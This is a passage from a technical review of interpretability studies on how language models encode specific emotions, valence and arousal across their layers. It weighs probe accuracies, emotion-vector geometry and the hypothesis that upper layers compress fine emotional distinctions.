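|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.1 |

Near the ceiling, AUROC understates such differences. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a d′ of about 4.4 and 0.933 to about 2.1, so a drop of 6.6 points means the separation fell by about half. A late fall in d′ from 6 to 4.4 would lower AUROC by only 0.001, so compression is possible even if the curve stays flat at this height.

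A fall would be easier to detect in the scores on the scenes without emotion words, but Keeman reports only their peaks, not their values at the last layer. The samples are also small, with 12 scenes per emotion. The 95% confidence interval for the smallest instruction-tuned model runs from 0.904 to 0.963, so a fall of two or three points could go undetected. Keeman wrote all the scenes alone, and no independent panel checked which emotions they convey.

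The models separated emotional from neutral text in their early layers and identified specific emotions best in later ones, so detail increased with depth, whereas the compression hypothesis predicts that the upper layers lose detail. Even if the distinction between emotional and neutral text survives better than finer ones, it is not a division by valence or arousal, since grief and ecstasy both count as emotional.

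In another of Keeman's tests, disabling the attention step of one layer in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B cut accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the scenes without them. No single attention layer was this important in the larger models. Keeman also copied hidden states from a text with emotion words into the model's processing of a scene about a different emotion, and concluded that the copied states signaled that something emotional was happening, but not which emotion it was. This test used only 17 pairs of texts.

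In four of the six models, the hidden states clustered more by whether a text contained emotion words than by which emotion it expressed, even though probes identified the emotions almost perfectly. Iyer and colleagues found a similar gap between clustering and probe results.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau with 13 emotions in ten models from five families. They used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 event descriptions whose writers reported what they had felt, and probed the last token of a prompt that asked for the emotion. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked by layer 10 of 16 (depth 0.63) and did not rise noticeably afterwards. The other models also plateaued around the middle layers.

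This experiment could hardly have found a fall in accuracy in the last layers, because Tak and colleagues kept only the texts for which the model named the right emotion, at least 2,700 per model. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final hidden state by one weight vector per token and comparing the resulting scores. Those weights are a linear classifier, and on these texts they always give the right emotion word the highest score. The 13 emotions must therefore be linearly separable in the last hidden state for these texts, though not necessarily for texts the model labeled wrongly.

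The same kind of selection affects a study of jealousy. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) examined how eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters represent jealousy and two of its causes: another person's superiority, and how much the area of comparison matters to one's self-image. For each concept, they started with 200 pairs of nearly identical stories, one high and one low in the concept, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. They averaged the difference between the two stories' hidden states over the training pairs to get a direction, then tested whether it ranked the stories in new pairs correctly. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers and stabilised near 100% in the middle and late ones.

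Guessing would be right half the time in this task, and the two stories differ mainly in the concept. Shou and Guan therefore show that a specific emotional concept can remain readable in the upper layers, but they did not test whether jealousy stays distinct from a similar emotion such as resentment. They also found that directions from early layers sometimes scored well but worked poorly in later layers, and they suspect these directions picked up surface features such as sentence length.

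### The prompt can move the peak

Tak and colleagues placed the best layers for emotion in the middle of the network, whereas Di Palma and colleagues had found them near the bottom. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that differences in prompts and datasets explained the disagreement. They trained logistic probes for six emotions on the last token at every layer of five chat models. The texts came from four datasets, one of which they also used in a version with the emotion words masked. They presented each text in four ways:

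- with no instruction
- after a short question asking which emotion it expresses
- after a longer instruction asking for the same thing
- after a question and two solved examples

On tweets, the prompt had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B's curve:

| Prompt | Highest accuracy | Depth of the peak | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57% | 0.13 to 0.25 | 54% |
| Short question | 81% | 0.81 to 0.88 | 79% |
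| Longer instruction | 58% | 0.19 to 0.31 | 56% |
| Question with two examples | 78% | 0.78 to 0.84 | 75% |

Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that a model keeps the emotion accessible up to the last layer when its next word depends on the emotion, and may otherwise replace it with something more useful. The longer instruction complicates this account because it also asks for the emotion, yet its curve looks like the one without any instruction. They had included it as a control for prompt length, and the result shows that the examples did not help only by making the prompt longer. It also shows that asking for the emotion is not always enough to keep it accessible at the last token.

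Maheswaran and Desarkar report accuracy at every layer, so their study gives the most complete record of falls in accuracy in the upper layers. Their dialogue results are best set aside, because probes on Gemma-2-9B reached 99% on dialogues after only two layers, which would be surprising unless closely related dialogues appeared in both the training and the test data. The remaining 79 accuracy curves end between 0 and 5 points below their peaks, with an average drop of 1.7 points.

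Most of these falls are small enough to be noise. The crowd-enVENT test set has 660 texts, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the standard error on the 2,000 tweets is about one point. Picking the highest of 16 to 42 such scores could by itself produce a gap this large.

One larger fall begins before the upper layers and mostly reverses. When Llama-3.2-3B read tweets without an instruction, accuracy dropped from 56% at about depth 0.3 to 48% at about depth 0.7, then recovered to 54% at the last layer. A drop of eight points on 2,000 tweets is too large to be chance. Later layers cannot create information, so the model must have kept the lost distinctions somewhere the probe could not read them. If measurements had stopped at depth 0.7, this dip could have looked like compression.

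Maheswaran and Desarkar also looked for a direction for each emotion in the hidden states, and tested whether texts with that emotion lie further along it than other texts. On crowd-enVENT, the layers that did best on this test were all in the top third of Llama-3.1-8B, and the best layer for disgust was the last. Directions from different datasets also became more alike in the later layers, and in Gemma-2-9B some had pointed in opposite directions near the bottom. These results suggest that representations of specific emotions become more consistent with depth. However, the comparison texts could express any other emotion, so most comparisons were easier than telling fear from nervousness.

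### Finer labels and stability across layers

Sets of six to thirteen emotions leave out many of the closest distinctions in GoEmotions. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) reports accuracy on 27 GoEmotions labels in Qwen3-8B, but only for seven layers between 16 and 28. It labels each hidden state with the emotion whose direction is closest to the state's own. Accuracy was 21.7% at layer 20, 30.5% at layer 22, 33.6% at layer 26 and 35.1% at layer 28, against 8.2% for a random baseline. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so these measurements stop at depth 0.78 and miss most of the region where compression should appear. Accuracy also rose above 33.6% between layers 22 and 26 before dipping at layer 26 and recovering at layer 28, so a single drop between neighbouring measurements is weak evidence of a trend.

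In the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, the same method worked best at layer 26 (depth 0.65), with 39.4% accuracy. Layers 28 and 30 did no better, which is consistent with a decline but does not establish one. *Emotion2Skill* also compares accuracy with the ratio of scatter between emotions to scatter within them. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.21 between layers 20 and 22, while accuracy rose by almost nine points. Geometric separation can therefore fall while classification accuracy rises, even within one model.

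Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, measured how stable the order of emotions is across layers instead of accuracy. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each text and found the directions along which these averages varied most. They then ranked the emotions by average position along each direction and compared the rankings from different layers. The average rank correlations for the top three directions were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80, where 1 means an identical order. With the GoEmotions labels, which are more numerous, they were 0.92, 0.74 and 0.73.

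The upper layers could compress the emotions without changing their order. If fear and nervousness moved closer together but didn't change places, their ranks would stay the same. The correlations show that the order changed little from layer to layer, but they don't measure the distances between emotions.

Reichman and colleagues also counted how many individual neurons distinguish an emotion from all the others with an AUROC above 0.9. The share was 76% in the first layer, peaked at 79% in layer 26, and was 76.3% in the last layer. It fell only slightly after layer 26, but the test was probably too easy to reveal a larger loss. They rewrote neutral sentences to express different emotions and scored each neuron by its strongest response to any token. A single emotional word could therefore be enough for a neuron to pass the threshold, which would explain why so many neurons were selective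 after just one layer.

If upper layers merged specific emotions, studies with more numerous and more similar labels should find larger late falls. The existing results show no such relationship. Differences in prompts, readout positions and test difficulty could hide one, however, and the only curve with 27 labels stops before the upper layers. The other experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Classes | Readout position | Peak depth | Late drop |
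|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B | 7 | last token | 0.75 | 1.1 points |
| Zhang and Zhong, Llama-3.2-3B | 7 | last token | 0.5 | 0.8 points |
| Bollepally and colleagues | 10 | average over tokens | 0.39 | decline of unstated size |
| Keeman, texts with emotion words | 8 | colon after "Answer" | 0.52 to 1 | none visible, scores at ceiling |
| Tak and colleagues | 13 | last token | middle layers (0.63 in Llama-3.2-1B) | little change, correctly answered texts only |
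| Maheswaran and Desarkar, without dialogues | 6 | last token | 0.13 to 1, depending on prompt, model and dataset | 0 to 5 points, average 1.7 |
| Shou and Guan | 2 (high or low) | last token | middle to late layers | none visible, near 100% |
| Reichman and colleagues, share of selective neurons | each emotion against the rest | strongest response to any token | about 0.8 | 2.7 points |

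## Do valence and arousal survive to the last layer?

A drop in accuracy on specific emotions in the late layers counts as compression only if the broad groups hold steady over the same layers. The valence groups mostly do, since pleasant and unpleasant emotions are still separate close to the last layer in most of the models researchers have measured, although valence is not always the largest difference among emotions there. Arousal is harder to find at any depth, and the results vary with the layer, the list of emotions and the texts.

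### How emotion vectors are built

Much of this evidence comes from emotion vectors instead of probes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, published the reference study, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which they extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also used them to steer its behaviour. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a model whose weights are public. The procedure has four steps:

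1. A language model writes short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, without naming it. Each emotion gets 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in all.
2. The model under study reads every story. At each layer, researchers average its hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They average the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtract the average over all emotions.
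4. They remove the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary most, since these probably reflect such things as length and formatting.

In symbols, the third step gives

vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄

where h̄ₑ is the average hidden state for emotion e and h̄ is the average over all 171 emotions. The fourth step subtracts the part of vₑ that lies along the neutral directions pₖ:

vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ·pₖ) pₖ

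The sum includes just enough directions to account for half of the variation in the neutral dialogues. In Hollowell's model, this removed 18% of the variation among the emotion vectors.

Each layer now has 171 points. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which they vary most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation (PC2), without using human ratings. Researchers then compute the correlation r between the emotions' positions along a component and the valence or arousal ratings that psychologists published in 1977 for 45 of the emotions. An r of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

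Hollowell reports from the original study that, about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component correlated with valence (r = 0.81) and the second with arousal (r = 0.66). They explained about 27% and 14% of the variance, respectively. The arrangement of the emotions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward. Because the correlations come from a single layer, they show that emotions are broadly arranged by valence and arousal at that depth, but not how that arrangement changes by the last layer.

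Such a correlation shows whether the emotions are in the right order on average. It doesn't show whether a probe could classify a single comment, because averaging over 1,200 stories removes nearly all the scatter of individual texts. The correlation also depends on valence being the largest source of variation. Suppose valence contributes 30 units of variance at two neighbouring layers, while an unrelated difference, such as how much dialogue the stories contain, grows from 20 units to 40. PC1 then follows valence at the lower layer and dialogue at the upper one, so its correlation with valence drops to about zero, even though valence is as strong as before and is now PC2. A high correlation at the last layer is therefore good evidence that valence survives, but a low one is poor evidence that it has gone.

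### Gemma-2-27B from the first layer to the last

Hollowell measured all 46 layers of the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has had no instruction tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories. Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Hollowell chose layer 31 (numbering from 0) in advance to match the original study. At that layer, PC1 correlated with valence at 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85) and PC2 with arousal at 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80). The intervals are wide because only 45 emotions had ratings.

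The averages over six groups of layers are as follows. The last column gives the number of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours that are the same as at layer 31:

| Layers | Depth | Valence r | Arousal r | PC1's share of variation | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.02–0.26 | 0.465 | 0.229 | 29% | 6.93 |
| 12–21 | 0.28–0.48 | 0.476 | 0.245 | 35% | 7.09 |
| 22–26 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.685 | 0.272 | 29% | 8.82 |
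| 27–34 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 | 27% | 9.76 |
| 35–40 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 27% | 9.55 |
| 41–45 | 0.91–1 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 32% | 8.47 |

The correlation with valence rises steeply around the middle of the network, where emotion words also become readable in the model's vocabulary. It averages 0.735 from layer 27 to layer 40 and falls to 0.648 over the last five layers, still well above its level in the lower half. This drop of 0.09 is small compared with the confidence intervals, which reflect uncertainty about which emotions happen to have ratings. But the calculation uses the same 45 emotions at every layer, so the change between layers is more certain than the intervals suggest.

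PC1's share of the variation rises over the same layers, from about 27% in layers 27 to 34 to about 42% at the last layer. Valence may not explain this rise, because PC1 follows the valence ratings less closely in the last five layers than before. On its own, the rise resembles compression in the sense that coarse structure dominates the geometry, but the share was also 43% at layer 10, near the bottom of the network.

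PC1's share can also grow without the other differences among emotions shrinking, if the emotion vectors get longer. They are longest at the last layer. When PC1's share rises from 27% to 42%, the share of everything else falls from 73% to 58%, and an increase of about 12% in the vectors' length would offset that fall. With a larger increase, the emotions would be further apart in the remaining directions too.

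#### The drop in length near the end

Hollowell treats the geometry from layer 42 onward as not comparable with the geometry at layer 31. Hidden states normally get longer as each layer adds to them. In Gemma-2-27B, their average length rises from about 940 after the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. The one large drop is between layers 42 and 43, from 29,200 to 25,100, which can happen only if the new update partly cancels what was already there. This drop is in the length of whole hidden states, whereas the emotion vectors are differences between averages, and their length grows almost without interruption.

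Hollowell attributes the drop in the hidden states' length to the model's final normalisation, which multiplies some dimensions by as much as 82. That step comes after the last layer, so it cannot directly affect the hidden state at layer 43, though the upper layers may have adapted to it during training. The drop in length doesn't fully explain why the emotions' arrangement changes. Hollowell compared the angles between emotion vectors at each layer with those at layer 31, and the similarity was 0.998 in layers 35–40 but 0.949 in the last five. Shortening every hidden state by the same factor would leave these angles unchanged, and the similarity began to fall at layer 41, before the length did.

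The final layer may be unusual in this model. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An apparent effect of instruction tuning on how stable the geometry is in the middle and late layers came from the final layer of the base 27B model. Curves that run to the final layer should show it separately instead of averaging it with its neighbours.

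#### Why intact neighbours count against a merger

For each emotion, Hollowell listed the ten others whose vectors point in the most similar directions. In the last five layers, an average of 8.47 of the ten were also on the emotion's list at layer 31. At that layer, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant side of PC1. If the upper layers had merged these 93 into one point, with only noise between them, each emotion's ten neighbours would be a random selection from the other 92, and only about one (10 × 10/92 ≈ 1.1) would match its earlier list.

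The neighbour lists were still largely intact at layer 43, after the drop in length. Hollowell concludes that the late change concerns the size of the hidden states and their conversion into output, not a reorganisation of meaning. The lists rule out a complete merger of the emotions, but like the stable rankings that Reichman and colleagues found, they are compatible with a milder compression that shrinks distances without changing their order. Averaging over 1,200 stories also removes so much noise that even tiny remaining differences would preserve the order, while a probe reading single texts might already confuse the emotions.

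#### What the word embeddings already contain

Some of this geometry exists before the first layer runs. Hollowell built emotion vectors using only the input embeddings of the tokens in the same stories. PC1 correlated with valence at 0.48 and PC2 with arousal at 0.18. The similarities among the 171 emotions agreed with those at layer 31 about as well as the similarities from the first twelve layers did (0.88 against 0.89). The stories never name their emotion, but stories about cheerful and miserable characters evidently use different words, and averaging the embeddings of those words is enough to order the emotions roughly by valence.

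This complicates the claim that valence survives, because an average over many tokens may still contain much of the information about the original words at the top of the network. Hollowell did not test whether the valence direction at layer 31 is the one already present in the embeddings or a new one that follows the same ratings.

The vectors for near-synonyms also moved closer together well before the upper layers. The angle between those for "afraid" and "scared" narrowed from about 16° in the embeddings to 9° at layer 31. If similar emotions converge in this model, some of that happens in the first two-thirds of the network. Because the vectors are averages, a smaller angle does not show whether individual texts became harder to tell apart. The texts may also have become less scattered around each average.

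### Valence in other models

In the six Gemma 2 models, PC1's correlation with valence at two-thirds depth was between 0.71 and 0.78, with little difference between the smallest and the largest. The depth profile is much less consistent across model families. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and both models read both sets. These are PC1's correlations with human valence ratings at selected layers:

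| Model | Layer | Stories by Apertus-8B | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| | 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| | 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| | 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| | 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | 30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

In Apertus-8B, valence appears on PC1 only in the upper half of the network and is still there at layer 31, the last one measured. Toward the end, the correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.59 with one set of stories and rises slightly with the other. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks early and then drops sharply within a single layer. Most of the values after that drop are hard to distinguish from chance, because with 171 emotions, a component unrelated to valence would show a correlation stronger than 0.15 about one time in twenty.

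In Gemma-4-E4B, PC1 stops following valence halfway up the model, more likely because the order of the components changes than because the valence information is lost. Such a loss would contradict the compression claim. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of the emotions at different layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. For Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers and changed smoothly with depth. They conclude that the model preserves the valence information even where PC1 no longer follows it.

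A CKA of 0.73 does not establish this on its own. Take a layer where three directions carry 40%, 40% and 20% of the variation, and let the first of them be valence. If the next layer deleted valence completely and left the other two alone, the CKA between the layers would still be about 0.75:

(0.4² + 0.2²) / (√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) × √(0.4² + 0.2²)) ≈ 0.75

The better argument is that deleting a direction this large would produce a visible break between layers 16 and 17, and van der Ben and colleagues found none. A probe trained at each layer to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions would settle the question.

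Something similar may explain the late start in Apertus-8B. With the stories by Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation is 0.37 at layer 1, then stays between 0.089 and 0.092 from layer 2 to layer 11. The arrangement of the emotions also hardly changes across those layers. One large, unrelated component could be hiding the valence differences there. If so, "emergence" and "collapse" in the two models describe changes in which difference is largest, rather than the model gaining or losing information about valence.

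A supervised method avoids this problem by looking for valence in several components at once. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 27 GoEmotions labels from the last token of each comment, subtracting the average for neutral comments. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PC1's correlation with valence peaked at 0.89 in layer 4 and was above 0.80 in most middle layers. A regression on several components raised the peak to 0.97.

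Sun and colleagues first ran the regression with the model's own valence ratings of the 27 emotion words, then repeated it with human ratings. The two resulting valence directions had a cosine similarity above 0.90 (1 means the same direction) at every layer of all three models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They also found that the emotions form a rough circle at layer 31, at the end of the 32-layer Llama model, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Choi and Weber also found significant agreement with human ratings in each of the last 14 layers of Mistral-7B.

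#### Sentiment probes

Positive and negative sentiment in reviews is closely related to valence, and probes for it measure single texts instead of averages. Di Palma and colleagues tested three Llama models on film reviews and found that last-token accuracy was highest near the middle of the network: layer 8 of 16 in the 1B model, layer 13 of 28 in the 3B model, and layer 11 or 14 of 32 in the 8B model, depending on the dataset. The best scores were between 88% and 95%. In the two larger models, accuracy for six emotions peaked at earlier layers, but on a different dataset, so the difference may be due to the texts instead of the number of labels.

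We can infer little from a mid-network peak about how far accuracy falls afterwards. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports sentiment probes for four diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In all four, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off in the upper layers. In the 12-layer MDLM, it rose from 80.9% at layer 0 to 84.7% at layer 8, and was 84.4% at layer 11.

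Valence can also be clearest near the top of a conventional model. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) uses the first principal component of the average hidden states for nine emotions as a valence axis. In Qwen3-8B, this axis worked best at block 31 of 36. Language models do not all represent valence most clearly at the same depth.

#### Good and bad news at different depths

Valence may not behave as one scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) compared prompts that differ only in the outcome, such as acceptance to a PhD programme, rejection, or an email that reveals neither. The study used activation patching to measure which hidden states influence the output. While a model processed the neutral version, Venkatesh replaced part of its hidden states at one layer with those from the good or bad version, then measured how much the next-word scores shifted between words such as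 "congratulations" and words such as "sorry".

In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect of good news peaked 53–66% of the way through the layers, and the effect of bad news peaked at 14–27%. This difference in depth was statistically significant in all three models overall, though not for career prompts in the largest one (p = 0.069). *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar order in another model, where probes decoded pain intensity best at layers 1 to 3 and pleasure intensity best at layers 9 to 15.

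The peak for bad news can come early even if the information persists in the upper layers. Replacing the hidden state of a word like "rejected" in a lower layer changes what all later layers can read from it. By the upper layers, attention has already copied the news to other positions, so replacing the original word's state has less effect. Venkatesh suggests that words for bad outcomes may also be easier to recognise without context.

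There is also some doubt about how Venkatesh defines the peak, which is the layer with the maximum change in the score. Bad news should lower the score, so the method would select the wrong layer in those cases unless "maximum" refers to the absolute size of the change. If the asymmetry is real, a study of late-layer compression should plot pleasant and unpleasant emotions separately, because an average curve could stay flat while one rose and the other fell.

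The compression claim requires coarse groups to stay readable into the upper layers, and on this evidence valence largely does. Its readability declines slightly at the end of Gemma-2-27B and shows no consistent decline in Apertus-8B, but Gemma-4-E4B may be an exception. This support is indirect because most of it comes from averages, and none of these studies measured d′ for pleasant against unpleasant emotions at every layer.

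### Arousal

In Gemma-2-27B, arousal aligns consistently with one component at a later layer than valence does. With the same sign convention at all layers, PC2's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It was stably positive only from layer 27 (depth 0.61) onward. It reached 0.67 at layer 31, peaked at 0.74 at layer 38 and averaged 0.65 over the last five layers. The correlation for arousal fell near the end by about as much as the one for valence, but not below its level in layers 27 to 34.

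The early sign changes make arousal seem to appear more suddenly than it does. At layer 26, the best combination of PC2 and PC3 already had an absolute correlation of 0.71 with arousal, compared with 0.41 for PC2 alone. At layer 40, the combination reached 0.81. The model had separated emotions by arousal before layer 27, but along a direction that did not match any single component. Sofroniew and colleagues had noticed the same mixing of PC2 and PC3 in Claude.

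PC2 also measures more than the strength of valence: Hollowell found a correlation of just 0.24 between the two at layer 31.

#### The choice of emotions and layer

Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on which emotions are included. When Hollowell recalculated the components from random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal no longer fell on PC2 in two-thirds of the sets, and the median correlation dropped to 0.43. This resolves an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions and found that no component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

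Sun and colleagues' regression on several components recovered arousal with a correlation of 0.87, or 0.95 with human ratings as the target. But 27 emotions are few for such a regression. Without a penalty on large weights, ten components unrelated to arousal would explain on average 10/26, or 38%, of the variance in 27 ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. Their penalty reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

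The regression's arousal direction was also less certain than its valence direction. The arousal directions based on human and model ratings had a cosine similarity above 0.65 at every layer, compared with above 0.90 for valence. When Sun and colleagues tested the directions on 44,728 single words, the highest correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They note that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

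The correlation between PC2 and arousal can change noticeably from one layer to the next. In the base 2B model of the follow-up study, Hollowell found that it was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Across the six models, the arousal correlation at two-thirds depth ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, while the valence correlations stayed within 0.07 of one another. A fall in the arousal correlation between two late layers would need to be larger than such jumps, or continue over several layers, to count as a trend.

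#### The choice of stories

Van der Ben and colleagues found that PC2's correlation with arousal depended mainly on which model had written the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus-8B, but with stories by Gemma-4-E4B it reached 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-4-E4B. Since both models showed higher correlations with the same stories, the difference probably lies in the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4-E4B's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they did not test this.

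The late layers of the two models then differ again. These are the correlations with the stories by Gemma-4-E4B:

| Model | Layer | Valence (PC1) | Arousal (PC2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 26 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| | 30 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| | 31 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| | 36 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| | 40 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

At the top of Apertus-8B, arousal disappears from PC2 while valence remains steady. In Gemma-4-E4B, arousal is clearest in the upper layers, where valence is missing from PC1. Either pattern could result from a change in the order of the components. Hollowell's results for layers 26 and 27 show how easily such a change can affect arousal, and van der Ben and colleagues examined only the first two components.

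#### Is arousal already in the words?

Hollowell infers from the weak correlation in the embeddings (0.18) that the network must compute arousal in its layers. That inference may be too strong, because PC2 is only one direction in the embeddings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes supervised fits of human ratings for 13,915 English words to GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors with no layers. The fits correlated with valence at 0.73 and with arousal at 0.58. Fixed word vectors can therefore carry information about arousal, though less than about valence, and it may take a supervised search to find it. A probe for arousal on averaged hidden states should be compared with the same probe on the embeddings.

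Arousal persists to the end of Gemma-2-27B, where the correlation over the last five layers is nearly as high as at the layer chosen in advance. In other models, the evidence depends too much on the method to say whether arousal survives. The claim that upper layers compress emotions into groups based on both valence and arousal therefore has less support than the same claim about valence alone. Pairwise probes, such as one for fear against sadness, would not depend on which component represents arousal.

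## What happens when fine and coarse groupings are compared in the same model?

Specific emotions and valence have mostly been studied in separate experiments, with different models, texts and readout positions. Two studies from 2026 examine both in the same models, using comments from GoEmotions. Choi and Weber report the closest published match to the compression claim. In their results, the average separation between emotions dips slightly near the top, while in at least one model the broad layout of the emotions still resembles human ratings. Iyer and colleagues found that broad groups dominate the geometry, but that clusters match the 28 specific labels best in the upper part of every model they tested. Neither study tracks fine and coarse distinctions separately across layers.

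### A map of emotions from pairwise probes

Choi and Weber measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a probe could tell them apart. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each comment with the GoEmotions labels in random order and asked for one label. They kept the comments for which the model's answer matched the human label, and used only emotions with at least 100 such comments. This left 20 emotions (190 pairs) in Gemma and 16 emotions (120 pairs) in Mistral. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over all input tokens. For each pair of emotions, they discarded comments from the more common one to equalize the numbers, then trained a logistic probe on 80% of the remaining comments and tested it on the other 20%.

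The more accurately a probe separates two emotions, the further apart they count as being. Classical multidimensional scaling then converts the table of distances into positions. It squares every distance and computes

B = −½ J D² J

where D² is the table of squared distances and J is a matrix that subtracts the average of each row and column. The two eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates of the emotions on a flat map. In both models, the map looks like a V. Positive emotions such as joy, love and gratitude lie along one arm, negative ones such as sadness, anger and disgust along the other, and neutral is near the point where the arms meet.

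To compare the map with human judgments, Choi and Weber used ANEW's valence and arousal ratings. They centred both sets of points, then rotated and rescaled the model's map to bring it as close as possible to the ratings. The fit is

R² = 1 − (squared distance that remains) / (total squared distance of the ratings from their centre)

A rotation can produce some fit even between unrelated maps. They therefore shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times, repeated the fit each time, and counted a layer as aligned if fewer than about 5% of the shuffled maps fitted as well as the real one. They also tried a second way of drawing the map, UMAP, which concentrates on keeping each emotion near its closest neighbours, and repeated the whole analysis on a much larger model:

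| Model | Layers | Aligned layers, classical scaling | Aligned layers, UMAP | Comments the model labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 36 | 41 | 19.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 10 | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 | 21.3% |

With classical scaling, Mistral's aligned layers include all of the last 14, and Llama's are mostly in the later part of the network. For Gemma, the count alone doesn't show whether the six layers without alignment are near the top. Mistral's number of aligned layers drops from 17 to 10 with UMAP, so its result depends partly on the mapping method.

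### What the late dip averages over

Average accuracy across all pairs peaked at layer 20 in Gemma (depth 0.48) and layer 27 in Mistral (depth 0.84), then fell slightly toward the end. It stayed above 90% in every layer of Gemma and ranged from about 55% to 89% in Mistral. Mistral's last 14 layers start at a depth of about 0.6, so they include the peak and the dip after it. Within those layers, pairs became slightly harder to separate on average, while the overall layout still matched human ratings. On the surface, this fits the first two parts of the compression claim.

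However, the average combines fine and coarse comparisons. Gemma's 20 emotions consist of eight positive ones, seven negative ones, four ambiguous ones and neutral. Only 55 of the 190 pairs are within one sentiment class, like anger and annoyance. The other 135 are between classes, like anger and gratitude. In Mistral, 33 of the 120 pairs are within a class. In each model, therefore, more than 70% of the pairs in the average should stay apart if the compression hypothesis is correct.

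Suppose accuracy on Gemma's 55 within-class pairs fell by three points near the top of the model and accuracy on the other pairs did not change. The overall average would fall by 0.9 points. A uniform loss of 0.9 points on every pair would lower the average by the same amount, but it would not be compression. Choi and Weber have the data to distinguish these cases because they measured probe accuracy for every pair at every layer. Averaging the two kinds of pair separately would come close to a direct test, although in Gemma the ceiling on accuracy would still make a loss look smaller for the easier pairs.

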